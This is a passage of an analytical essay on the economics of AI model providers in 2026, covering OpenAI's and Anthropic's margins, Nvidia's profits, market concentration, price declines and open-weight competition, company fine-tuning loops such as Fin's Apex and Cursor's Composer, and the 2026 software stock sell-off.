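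Both companies appear to make money each time a customer uses a model. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. OpenAI's was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier, according to 龙 in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. That left OpenAI about $2.2 billion, but it spent $8.6 billion on research, mostly to build better models.

Anthropic's margin is less certain. SemiAnalysis estimated that its gross margin on running models rose from about 38% to more than 70% within a year, while PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put its gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter. Neither firm had seen the accounts. The filing gives only a total for computing, which includes both serving customers and training. After paying for all of it, Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left in the second quarter and 42% in the third.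 PitchBook's estimate therefore looks too low, unless Anthropic pays the cloud companies large commissions for selling its models. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed those payments, though 44% of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Google's position is harder to measure, because its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't report its Gemini models as a separate business. The closest figures it reports are for its cloud division, which made an operating profit of $3.6 billion on revenue of $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but those figures include a lot of ordinary cloud computing. Google doesn't need Gemini to make a profit soon, because it pays for the models out of its profits from search and advertising.

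Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the leading independent provider during 2026. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue fell from about 55% in the first quarter to about 37% in the third. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported data from Ramp, an American business payments company, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April. OpenAI lost the lead too quickly to have had its customers locked in. But the same two companies led before and after the change, so the figures are also consistent with a duopoly.

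### Following a dollar down the chain

Suppose an insurer pays a software firm $1 to handle claims, and the firm passes 50 cents of that to Anthropic. If Anthropic's costs are the same share of revenue as in the third quarter of 2026, it spends 29 cents on computing and 23 cents on everything else, and loses nearly 2 cents.

The 29 cents pays for buildings, power and machines. DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a sceptic's list of reasons to expect an AI crash, puts hardware at about 60% of spending on AI data centres, which would be about 17 of the 29 cents. If all the hardware came from Nvidia, about 10 cents would end up as Nvidia's profit. That estimate is high because it ignores whatever the cloud company keeps and because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google. Even so, Nvidia probably earns more from the insurer's dollar than Anthropic does.

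Nvidia's accounts support this. On 17 November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its profit in those three months was greater than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic over nine months. The returns from AI have become very concentrated, but so far in chipmaking rather than in model development.

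That doesn't refute Nadella, because much of Nvidia's revenue doesn't yet come from people who use AI. Cloud companies buy chips years before they earn the money back, partly because model providers have promised to rent them. DSHR's Blog cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2.1 trillion in future business that the four largest cloud companies have under contract. Lenders and investors are assuming that the model providers will eventually earn enough to pay. If they do, more of the profit will shift to them, but if they don't, Nvidia's profit will shrink as well.

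Investors are still betting on the companies that build AI models. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price. That price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

### Forces that could leave only a few sellers

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra set out the standard argument for concentration in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They found fierce competition among the leading providers but expected the industry's cost structure to favour the largest. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. A $5 billion training bill would take 10% of revenue at a provider with $50 billion of sales, but 50% at one with $10 billion. The same model can also write software, review contracts and answer patients' questions,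 so a provider of general-purpose models can spread the cost over many industries.

Korinek and Vipra worry most about two outcomes. The market might *tip*, meaning that one provider gets so far ahead that customers, data and capital all flow to it and nobody can catch up. Or a company that owns several layers of the business might use one to favour another. Google already sells Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud, where they compete with its own Gemini models. It also invests in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity under a contract worth about $121.3 billion.

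Scarce computing capacity makes it harder for new AI companies to enter the market. Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments outside that total. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised cloud companies about $665 billion. A newcomer would have to compete for the same chips and power, and would probably pay the short-term prices that pushed Anthropic into a loss.

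Providers can also keep customers by selling the model together with software that uses it. For example, a programming team that has built its routines around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may stay even when another company's model is slightly better. A large customer base also gives the provider more usage data to learn from.

Bundling can also drive customers away. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a legal product. MBI Deep Dives cites a report that Anthropic at first told Cursor, which makes coding tools, that Claude Code was only a research effort. Cursor has since trained its own models.

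### Concentrated and still unprofitable

A market with few sellers isn't necessarily profitable. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its planes and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full. The comparison also helps explain prices. Even when only three or four airlines fly a route, they often cut fares until none of them makes much, because an empty seat earns nothing.

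Anthropic's costs are also hard to reduce in the short run. If its third-quarter revenue had been 10% lower and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion instead of $0.6 billion. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, but its customers had contracted to pay it only $13.8 billion in future. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stressed that most of these customers can leave whenever they like. Five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so decisions by a few of them could change its revenue a great deal.

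Companies' belief that only a few of them will dominate may itself reduce the profit. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, suggested in its 2026 annual economic report that this belief may be driving a race to invest. According to its reasoning, quoted on DSHR's Blog, each company spends more to improve its chance of winning, but the prize doesn't grow to match, so the sector's total gain after investment costs shrinks and could become negative. In that case, a few providers could dominate the market and still disappoint their investors.

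Customers also move between models fairly easily. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. He found that applications often used several models at once and that new models gained most of their users within weeks. Some releases took users from competitors, but others mainly attracted new use, which suggests that models differ enough for providers to keep some control over prices.

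Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still very fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a run of less popular Claude models and a strong model from OpenAI. Anthropic gets 44% of its revenue through Amazon's and Google's marketplaces, where customers can leave more easily because they can switch models without finding a new supplier.

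### What happens to prices

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, compares the cheapest models that reached certain scores on standard tests. It finds that the price of matching an earlier model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score.

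More recent price lists also show last year's ability getting cheaper while the best available model gets more expensive. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.7, and it charges $4 and $20 for the newer Opus 5.5. But it charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, a model for more demanding work.

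Price cuts have reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly. The company estimated that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about 3.5% of its revenue.

Open-weight models limit prices if buyers are willing to use them. When DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $5.22, compared with $30 for Opus 4.7 and $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway to many companies' models, and open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's traffic in July 2026. DSHR's Blog reproduces a comparison of the 20 most-used models by the economist Torsten Slok, in which Chinese models processed 80% as many tokens as American ones in May 2026 and 185% as many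 in June. A ratio that more than doubles in a month may depend on a few very heavy users, so it is a weak guide to the market.

Traffic also overstates how much money has moved. If open models handled 29% of all tokens at a sixth of the price of other models, they would receive only about 6% of the spending. That is a small loss of sales for the other models' providers, though the threat of losing more may keep their prices down.

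Buyers have been slow to use that threat. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens even though they cost about six times as much on average. Many customers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and did better on standard tests. Nagle and Yue estimated that if all of those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, saving about $25 billion in 2025. Some buyers may have had good reasons to pay more, such as security or technical support. Still, the result suggests that a provider can charge much more than its cheapest substitute without losing most of its business.

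Cheap models may not stay this cheap. DSHR's Blog also quotes a report that several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, raised their prices in 2026 because computing had become more expensive.

Amazon added an American substitute, the open-weight model Ergo, on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, beat Ergo on two coding tests. Amazon can give Ergo away because it earns money when customers run the model on Amazon's computers.

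Whether Ergo is a bargain depends on how easily its user can spot mistakes. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo. A company with 100 programming tasks can try Ergo on all of them for $10. If automatic checks reliably find the 35 failures, it can send those to Opus for another $35. The company completes at least as many tasks as it would have with Opus alone, for $45 instead of $100. Anthropic's sales to the company fall by about two-thirds. If the company can't detect failures, choosing Ergo saves $90 but leaves 20 more mistakes in the finished work. Opus is then the better buy if a mistake costs more than $4.50 on average, and most software mistakes cost far more than that.

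### Paying for more computing than a task needs

A provider can also earn more without raising its prices, by using more computing on each answer. Computing used to answer, rather than to train the model, is called *test-time compute*. The earlier example of an insurer that overpays for long answers follows the reasoning of *Test-Time Compute Games*, a paper that MBI Deep Dives discusses.

The paper's own example has the same 25% markup and value of 2 cents per percentage point of accuracy, but it adds a competitor. Two providers do the same task, such as diagnosing patients from their medical records, and each can run its model in a short mode or a long one. The first provider offers the better deal whatever the second does, so the user always chooses it. The first provider can then pick the more profitable long mode, even though the short mode would give the user and the provider a larger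 combined benefit.

With these numbers, one more cent of computing costs the user 1.25 cents, so it is worth buying only if it raises accuracy by at least 0.625 percentage points. The provider earns an extra quarter of a cent either way.

Only the first provider's lead over the second limits the waste. Suppose each of its answers leaves the user 6 cents better off than the second provider's would. The first provider could then add up to 4.8 cents of useless computing to each answer, and charge 6 cents for it, before the user would do better by switching. It would keep 1.2 cents as profit and pay the other 4.8 cents to the companies that supply its computing. A model provider's market power can therefore enrich cloud and chip companies more than the provider itself.

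The example depends on the fixed 25% markup. A provider free to raise its price could take the whole 6 cents without wasting anything. Padding therefore makes the most sense when customers compare the price per token and don't notice how many tokens they are buying. *Test-Time Compute Games* shows that providers have this incentive, but not how often they act on it.

Extra computing can raise the cost of an AI model much faster than it improves the results, according to figures published by Cursor. On its private test of coding requests from real users, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 69.8% at a medium setting, for $8.27 a task, and 72.9% at the highest setting, for $18.02. The improvement cost an average of more than $3 a point for each task. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% for 55 cents. Cursor designed the test and sells Composer, so its ranking of the models deserves some suspicion,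 but it had little reason to distort the comparison between two settings of the same Anthropic model. Customers choose the setting, so they can avoid the extra cost if they know what a point is worth to them.

### How much intelligence a task is worth

Nadella took up that question on 6 December 2026 in an essay called "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". One frontier is building more capable AI, and the other is using it well, which he calls the cost-to-outcome frontier. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks today's models are already good enough for much everyday office work, so a company should first ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". One of his examples is the decision engine, a small model that chooses from a fixed list of options in milliseconds. Microsoft uses these to decide whether a request needs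 a large model.

He borrows the idea from the economist George Stigler, who asked in *The Economics of Information* (1961) how long a shopper should look for a lower price. Suppose builders' quotes for a repair are spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000. The lowest of *n* quotes averages $1,000 + $1,000/(*n* + 1), which is $1,500 for one quote, $1,333 for two, $1,250 for three, $1,200 for four and $1,167 for five. If each quote takes $40 worth of the owner's time, the fourth is worth getting because it lowers the expected price by $50, but the fifth lowers it by only $33. By Stigler's reasoning, the owner should stop at four, even though a fifth builder might be cheaper.

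Intelligence works much the same way if each improvement in a model helps less than the last. Stigler's shopper can read the price on a quote, but a company often can't tell how much better an expensive model's answer is without a private evaluation.

The insurer with 48,000 water damage claims a year could apply Nadella's question to its choice of model. An agent that reads a 20,000-token file 50 times and writes 50,000 tokens costs $2.50 per claim with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With Fable 5.1 it costs $12.50. Suppose Fable settles one more claim in every hundred correctly. On ordinary claims, where a mistake costs $400, that saves an average of $4 per claim, which is less than the extra $10 for Fable. On large commercial claims, where a mistake costs $20,000, it saves an average of $200. If a tenth of the claims are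 large, the insurer can use Fable for those and Sonnet for the rest, and pay $168,000 a year instead of $600,000 for using Fable on everything.

This weakens the June essay's argument that a few models could take all the value. In this example, ordinary claims are 90% of the work, and a provider can't charge much for settling them if several cheap models do it well enough.

But most of the value may lie in the other 10%. The insurer's 4,800 large claims bring Fable's provider $60,000 a year at current prices, while Fable's extra accuracy on them is worth $960,000. If no other model could match that accuracy, the provider could raise its price a lot before the insurer would switch. A few companies could therefore capture a lot of value even if they handled only a small share of the world's AI work. The main protection against that is competition among the best models, and in 2026 there were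 at least three strong competitors.

The December essay does nothing to weaken Nadella's worry about commoditisation, since every insurer could buy the same $2.50 agent.

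## Can ordinary companies own their learning loop?

When every insurer can buy the same agent, Nadella proposes that each build a learning loop, so that its own tests and corrections keep improving its own AI. Several companies have done something like this and published figures. Most of the detailed figures come from software companies, and nearly all come from companies' tests of their own products.

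### What each step takes

A company first has to decide what counts as a good result. This work needs people who know the business rather than AI specialists, and it takes little more than their time, but a mistake here undermines every later step. For example, a customer-service department that counts a conversation as resolved whenever the customer leaves will train its model to make people give up.

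Traces are cheap to collect because software can record them while people work. Having adjusters also spend two minutes explaining each of the 2,640 corrections in the insurer's first quarter would take 88 hours, or about $5,300 at $60 an hour. Traces are also full of personal information, which is a harder problem than the cost. A water damage claim includes photographs of someone's home, and the record of how an adjuster handled it also shows how fast that adjuster works. In Germany, works councils have a say over systems that can monitor staff.

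Microsoft's tools can draw on a lot of this material. According to the keynote transcript *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft uses signals from Teams, Outlook, Word, Excel and PowerPoint to suggest what a company's agents should learn. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) explains that only people who could see the underlying data can use a model trained on it. That rule is sensible, but if the insurer puts a few confidential fraud investigations into the training data, most of its adjusters won't be able to use the model.

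The private evaluation costs more. If three senior adjusters each spend 20 minutes on each of 500 old claims, the work takes 500 hours and costs $30,000. A shorter test would cost less but be much less precise. A model that is right 80% of the time will usually score between about 76% and 84% on 500 claims, but could easily score anywhere from 69% to 91% on 50.

Luck is more likely to mislead a company that tests many versions and keeps the best. Suppose the insurer tries 20 versions of its agent on 100 claims, and each version's true accuracy is 80%. The top version will score about 87% by chance, so the insurer has to test it on new claims before concluding that it is better.

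Software can now help write the evaluation. At Build, a presenter showed Foundry reading an agent's past work and producing a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring it. She said she hadn't written any of the criteria. Generating criteria from past work saves time but may leave out something the agent has never done, such as asking whether a family has somewhere to sleep, so the adjusters still need to edit the list.

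Building the practice environment takes the rarest skills, as Microsoft's Excel team found. Engineers have to imitate every tool the agent uses, so it can practise sending a payment without any money leaving the company. If the imitation is too simple, the agent will learn habits that fail with real builders and customers.

The training run itself has become much easier. In the Build demonstration, the presenter chose a data set, added a *grader* (a program that scores each attempt) and submitted the job. The model's progress was visible within a couple of hours. Nadella admitted to Stratechery that earlier attempts at fine-tuning "kind of didn't work", because companies lacked the tools and any regular way to collect data. With better tools, a company's results depend mostly on its data and its grader, and a careless grader can still ruin a model.

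The company then has to deploy the model and decide how much of its work to check. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) described a Microsoft decision model that attaches a confidence score to each answer, so that software can pass doubtful cases to a person. If the insurer let its agent settle the high-confidence cases alone, it would get no corrections on them and might not notice for months that builders had raised their prices. Adjusters should therefore keep checking a random sample of these cases.

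### Whether the loop pays

Suppose the insurer hires two engineers at $300,000 a year each and spends $50,000 on computing. Including the evaluation and the adjusters' notes, the first year costs about $700,000.

The insurer handles 48,000 water damage claims a year. An agent built on Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.50 per claim, or $120,000 a year, which is the most the insurer could save on model fees if its own model cost nothing to run. Raising accuracy from 78% to 88% also spares the adjusters 4,800 corrections a year. At 15 minutes each, that saves $72,000 of their time, so the insurer gains at most $192,000 a year from the $700,000 it has spent.

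An insurer with ten times as many claims would gain about $1.9 million without needing ten times as many engineers. The wages in this estimate are guesses, and a company that trusts its model to work unchecked could gain more. Still, most of the cost of training is fixed while the benefit grows with volume, so the full loop favours large companies with a lot of repetitive work.

The evaluation is a much better buy. The insurer's yearly bill fell from $600,000 to $168,000 when it kept Fable 5.1 for large claims and used Sonnet for the rest. It would need an evaluation to know that this was safe, and the $432,000 yearly saving would cover the evaluation's $30,000 cost in less than a month.

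### Fin's Apex model

Fin, formerly called Intercom, sells an AI agent that answers customer-service questions for other companies. Its system has always combined several models. In 2025 Fin began replacing the ones it bought with models trained on its own data, but it still used a frontier model to write the answers, first OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0. In a March 2026 post quoted by MBI Deep Dives, Fin said its own model, Apex 1.0, was now handling almost all of its English chat and email conversations.

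One of Fin's largest customers, a gaming company, saw its resolution rate rise overnight from 68% to 75%. The share of conversations that still needed a human fell by 22%, from 32% to 25%. Fin also said that Apex was faster and far cheaper than other models and made up fewer facts.

These figures come from Fin, which chose the customer to mention, so the average gain may be smaller. The comparison also favors Apex because the model it replaced, Sonnet 4.0, came out in May 2025 and was about ten months old. Fin said that Apex resolved more issues than any other available model, but the seven-point jump doesn't measure its lead over the newest ones.

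Fin has done what Nadella recommends, but the gaming company rents Apex from Fin, much as Fin used to rent Sonnet from Anthropic. Fin can spread the cost of training over its many customers and sell each of them the result. In June 2026 Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, agreed to buy Fin, which would give the gaming company a much bigger supplier.

### Cursor's escape from its supplier

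Cursor relied heavily on Anthropic's models for its coding tools when Anthropic launched a rival product, Claude Code. Anthropic played down the launch as a research effort, but Cursor ended up buying its most important input from a competitor.

Cursor responded by building a private benchmark, CursorBench, from its users' real requests, then used reinforcement learning to train its own Composer models against it. According to MBI Deep Dives, the scoring rewards a model for following a program's existing design as well as for writing code that works. If a shop's software already has a standard way to look up a customer's address, a model could write a second one that works, but programmers would then have to maintain both.

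Composer 2.5 had a 63.2% success rate, using about 15,000 tokens and costing 55 cents per task. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at full effort, did barely better and cost nearly $8 per task, about 14 times as much. Fable 5 did clearly better than Composer, even at its medium setting. But dividing cost by success rate gives a cost per completed task of $11.85 for Fable and 87 cents for Composer.

Cursor trained Composer to do well on this test, so its score is probably a little too high. But the conclusion about cost would hold even if Composer's true success rate were only 20%, because a completed task would then cost $2.75, less than a quarter of what it costs with Fable.

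Few companies start with Cursor's advantages. Programmers use its product all day, they quickly find out whether the code runs, and Cursor employs people who can train models. An insurer may wait a year to find out that a settlement was wrong.

In June 2026 SpaceX, which also develops AI models, decided to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Within a few days, larger companies had moved to buy both of the best-known companies that had trained their own models to end their dependence on outside ones. The price suggests that what Cursor had built was worth a great deal, though SpaceX was also paying for Cursor's customers and staff.

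### Butter reports and tax advice

The clearest example outside software is Land O'Lakes, the dairy cooperative in Microsoft's Build demonstration. One task was to write a report about butter, which takes many manual steps and a lot of precision. The presenter said that even 80% accuracy wasn't good enough. Microsoft wrote rubrics for a good report, added the cooperative's documents and imitated its tools. After training, the system exceeded 90% on Land O'Lakes tasks. The presenter didn't give its score before training, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

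Nadella described the result to Stratechery as a model with 5 billion parameters matching one with 500 billion, but he told Latent Space that the team collected traces from GPT-5.5 and then got a higher score from the small model. On stage, several models worked together to produce the finished report, and the presenter described only one of them as fine-tuned. The reasoning model that Microsoft announced that day uses 35 billion parameters at a time, and the company's new 5-billion-parameter model was for coding. The demonstration is weak evidence that a tiny model can replace a giant one, though it is decent evidence that tuning helps with a precise, repetitive task.

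A company that copies Nadella's approach should also check its contract, because traces from GPT-5.5 include the model's answers, and OpenAI bans customers from using those answers to train competing models. The ban might cover a model that gives tax advice, though it is unlikely to cover one that writes butter reports.

Land O'Lakes has a more distinctive asset in its records of what grows well. Fortune's *Why Land O'Lakes is piloting a new AI tool called Oz* (2025) described an app, built with Microsoft, that helps farm advisers plan crops. The app draws on millions of data points that the cooperative gathered over 20 years, on subjects such as soil, pests and seed. A competitor could quickly buy a good report writer, but it would need many growing seasons to collect the same records. Oz was still an internal pilot in November 2025.

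Microsoft named six other early customers for Frontier Tuning, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault and the accounting firm EY, which planned to give a tuned tax agent to 75,000 staff. The most dramatic figure is from Microsoft's own human resources department, where the share of tasks that the system completed rose from 13% to 87%. The starting point was so low that the untuned system may have lacked the right documents and tools, which can be supplied without training. The department also said that it had worked with the product teams "until the results were undeniable", and stopping only when results look good tends to bias the reported figure upward.

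The support-desk study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond is better evidence, because outside researchers measured the effect and the AI assistant was trained on one company's chats. But the researchers compared agents who had the assistant with agents who had none, so they couldn't say how much the company's own chats added.

Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, is developing a medical model with Microsoft, which hopes to combine the textbook knowledge that models already have with the judgment of Mayo's doctors. The partners want to offer the model to hospitals around the world. Mayo is therefore agreeing to share its expertise with other hospitals, which is good for patients, and Mayo will presumably be paid for it. Companies can choose to sell their expertise in this way, although Nadella's essay treats the loss of expertise mainly as something that happens to them.

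### How projects fail

Companies publicise their failed AI projects much less often than their successful ones. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, cites a forecast by Gartner, a technology research firm, that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, for reasons including rising costs and unclear value. The forecast covers agents of every kind, most of which involve no training. But a learning loop could face both problems, because it adds cost at the start and may take a year to show a result.

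Nadella told Latent Space that the industry had underestimated how complex it is to make AI deliver value in real workplaces. He said preparing the context an agent needs takes an enormous amount of work. A company that tries to train a model before organizing its documents is likely to waste its money.

### When a better general model comes out

The most serious practical objection to the remedy is that even if a company tunes its model well, a newer general model can outperform it without any tuning. Figures from 2026 give this objection some support.

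Microsoft's tuned Excel model was comparable to GPT-5.4 in June, according to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so after months of work by specialists, the tuned model roughly matched the previous general model. Microsoft did better on tasks from McKinsey, where its tuned model beat GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by the end of July and GPT-6.1 by November, and beating GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of how the tuned model would compare with either.

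The cost advantage looks more durable. Microsoft put the saving at up to tenfold for Excel and tenfold for McKinsey, although the tenfold figure is a projection, according to a footnote. It compares how many output tokens a dollar buys, using list prices and estimated running costs for models of different sizes. If the tuned model needs twice as many tokens to finish a job, the saving falls to fivefold. In Cursor's results, too, Fable 5 beat Composer on quality but not on cost.

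A specialised model can also keep up if its developer keeps retraining it. In June, Microsoft compared its new reasoning model with Opus 4.6 on a hard coding test, although GitHub Copilot already offered Opus 4.8 that day. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the November coding model, MAI Code 2, achieves 96% of the performance of Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. Its coding quality is 2% below that of GPT-6.1 Sol, and it costs about 40% as much. Microsoft appears to have narrowed the gap in five months, though it chose the comparisons. A company with two engineers couldn't match that pace.

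If those two comparisons use the same tests and the same measure of price, they also imply that GPT-6.1 Sol has about 98% of the quality of Opus 5.5 at an eighth of the price, which Microsoft doesn't mention. A company that uses Opus could get most of the saving by switching to another general model, without any training, and should try that before it hires anyone.

A company that changes its underlying model can keep its evaluation and stored corrections, but not the trained weights. Microsoft released its first decision model in October 2026 and, on 17 November, an improved version built on a new base model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4. This shows that a team with well-kept data and tests can move to a competitor's model within weeks. Fin also changed its main model from GPT to Sonnet and then to Apex without starting again.

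A company may have to switch models for reasons unrelated to quality. In June, when Anthropic began keeping customers' prompts for 30 days, Palantir could stop offering Fable to its clients because it had other models. A company with no tested alternative would have had to accept the new terms or stop work. This is a good reason for a company to run the evaluation on a second supplier's model every few months, even if it has no plan to leave.

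The insurer can check whether its corrections still help by testing each new general model before and after training on them. Suppose training raises the score from 78% to 88% this year. If next year's model scores 86% untrained and 94% trained, the insurer's private knowledge still adds a lot. If it scores 93% untrained and 94% trained, the general model has caught up, and the insurer should stop paying for training and keep only the evaluation. Fin, Cursor and Microsoft haven't published before-and-after scores for successive models trained on one company's data. Those scores would be the most useful evidence on whether Nadella's remedy lasts.

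### The tools announced at Ignite

At Ignite, its November conference for business customers, Microsoft tried to make the loop easier to build. Microsoft (2026) again described its goal as a "frontier ecosystem", and Nadella told the audience that companies should own their "organization's intelligence and learning".

The main announcement was a set of connected tools in Foundry. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) explains that a company first defines a good answer. A tool called Insights then searches the agent's traces for recurring problems. For the insurer, it might find that the agent often misses damage behind kitchen units. Agent Optimizer proposes changes, which the company tests against the version already in use. A person must approve each new version before it replaces the working agent.

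Agent Optimizer can change an agent's instructions, its skills (reusable guides to particular tasks) or the model it uses. None of these changes requires training, so companies that can't train a model can still run a simple form of the loop. A company can undo a change to the instructions in minutes. Agent Optimizer can also search for cheaper set-ups that still meet the company's standard. Because it ranks many candidates, the top one may have scored well by chance, and users need to watch for this.

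Companies that do want to train can use Programmed Training, where they write the training program and Microsoft runs the computers. They avoid the distributed computing that gave the Excel team trouble, but they still need someone who can write the program. In June, companies could get Frontier Tuning only through Microsoft's engineers.

Many of these tools were still in preview in late November, meaning that customers could try them before Microsoft considered them ready. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported that Insights, which finds an agent's mistakes, was generally available, but the optimizer and the training options, which correct them, were in preview. The tool that lets experts rate and comment on traces was also in preview.

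Insights also reads traces from agents built with other companies' software, such as LangChain and CrewAI. In a more limited preview, customers could run open-weight models and agents on their own computer clusters. Both features reduce the dependence on Microsoft that critics of the June essay complained about, although customers would still use Microsoft's tools to manage the loop.

Microsoft also announced a product that compares a company's AI spending with the time saved and the estimated financial value. Microsoft's revenue grows with AI use, so the company should check the estimates of time saved against its own records.

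### Small firms

A firm that handles 2,400 claims a year, a twentieth of the insurer's number, would gain $9,600 a year from the full loop at the same rates. That wouldn't pay an engineer for two weeks. Even if Microsoft's tools cut the engineering cost by 90%, training a model would make no sense for this firm.

The company could still afford to evaluate models. One experienced person could prepare 100 old claims in about 33 hours, for $2,000. The result would be accurate only to within about eight percentage points, but that is enough to reject a bad model or to notice that a cheap one does nearly as well as an expensive one.

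Among small firms, those that sell expertise are better candidates for training. The Josh Bersin Company, a human resources advisory firm, is far smaller than EY or McKinsey but was also among Microsoft's first tuning customers. It has put its research into an AI product called Galileo, which it can sell to many clients. A firm like this can spread the cost of training over all its sales, unlike an insurance broker with one office.

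The broker could instead buy from a specialist, as the gaming company does from Fin. If 300 brokers each paid $3,000 a year, the seller would collect $900,000, enough to run a good loop for all of them. The brokers would get a better model than any of them could build. But they would all get the same one, so none would gain an advantage over the others, and the seller would hold the corrections.

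A small firm can keep the local knowledge that such a model lacks. The broker can take a minute to note that a certain builder's estimates always come out 15% too high, and give that note to any model from any supplier.

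## Are industries being hollowed out, and does the comparison with globalisation hold?

Few companies have built the kind of learning loop Nadella recommends. If he is right about what happens to companies without one, the industries most exposed to AI should already show some damage.

### What to look for

An industry shows signs of hollowing out when its margins fall, its customers leave, its jobs disappear and nobody passes on its skills, even though it produces as much as before, or more. If output falls too, people may just no longer want what the industry makes.

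Owners and workers don't always lose together. Suppose law firms review a million contracts a year, charging $1,000 for each and spending $800 to do it. AI lets them do a review for $200, competition brings the price down to $400, and clients order 1.5 million reviews. Revenue falls from $1 billion to $600 million, but profit rises from $200 million to $300 million. The partners are better off, though many of their junior lawyers have probably lost their jobs. If competition had pushed the price down to $250 and clients had still ordered 1.5 million reviews, profit would have fallen to $75 million and the partners would have been worse off too.

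Share prices are a poor measure of whether an industry is being hollowed out, because they reflect what investors expect over decades. Suppose a company will earn $100 million next year, investors discount future profits at 9% a year, and they expect those profits to grow by 3% a year forever. The company is worth about $1.67 billion. If investors decide that profits will never grow, its value falls by a third, to $1.11 billion, even if it hasn't lost any customers.

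### The software crash and the recovery

The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January 2026 and its low point in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Traders called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which means programs that customers rent by subscription. They feared that companies would use AI to write their own programs instead.

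After losing 26%, the index needed to rise by 35% to get back to where it was. It began to recover in late June, and by 6 October it was up 5% for the year. Profits were a big reason for the recovery. At the end of March, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 13.8% in 2026, but by October they expected 20.6%. Software shares then held up fairly well in November, when investors sold technology shares again and chipmakers fell hardest.

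Some software companies missed the recovery. هيربرت (2026) reported in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, that by 26 November the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were up 89% and 72% for the year. Salesforce and Adobe were each down more than 30%, and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, was down 58%. Investors had stopped treating software as one industry and now favoured companies with private data and large customer bases, which is close to Nadella's view of what protects a business.

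Salesforce's accounts look much healthier than its share price. In the quarter to 31 October its revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). About $470 million of that came from Informatica, which Salesforce had bought. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by about 8%. Salesforce's operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8%. Net income fell 2.5%, but operating profit grew by about a fifth, so the fall must have come from items such as interest, tax or investments.

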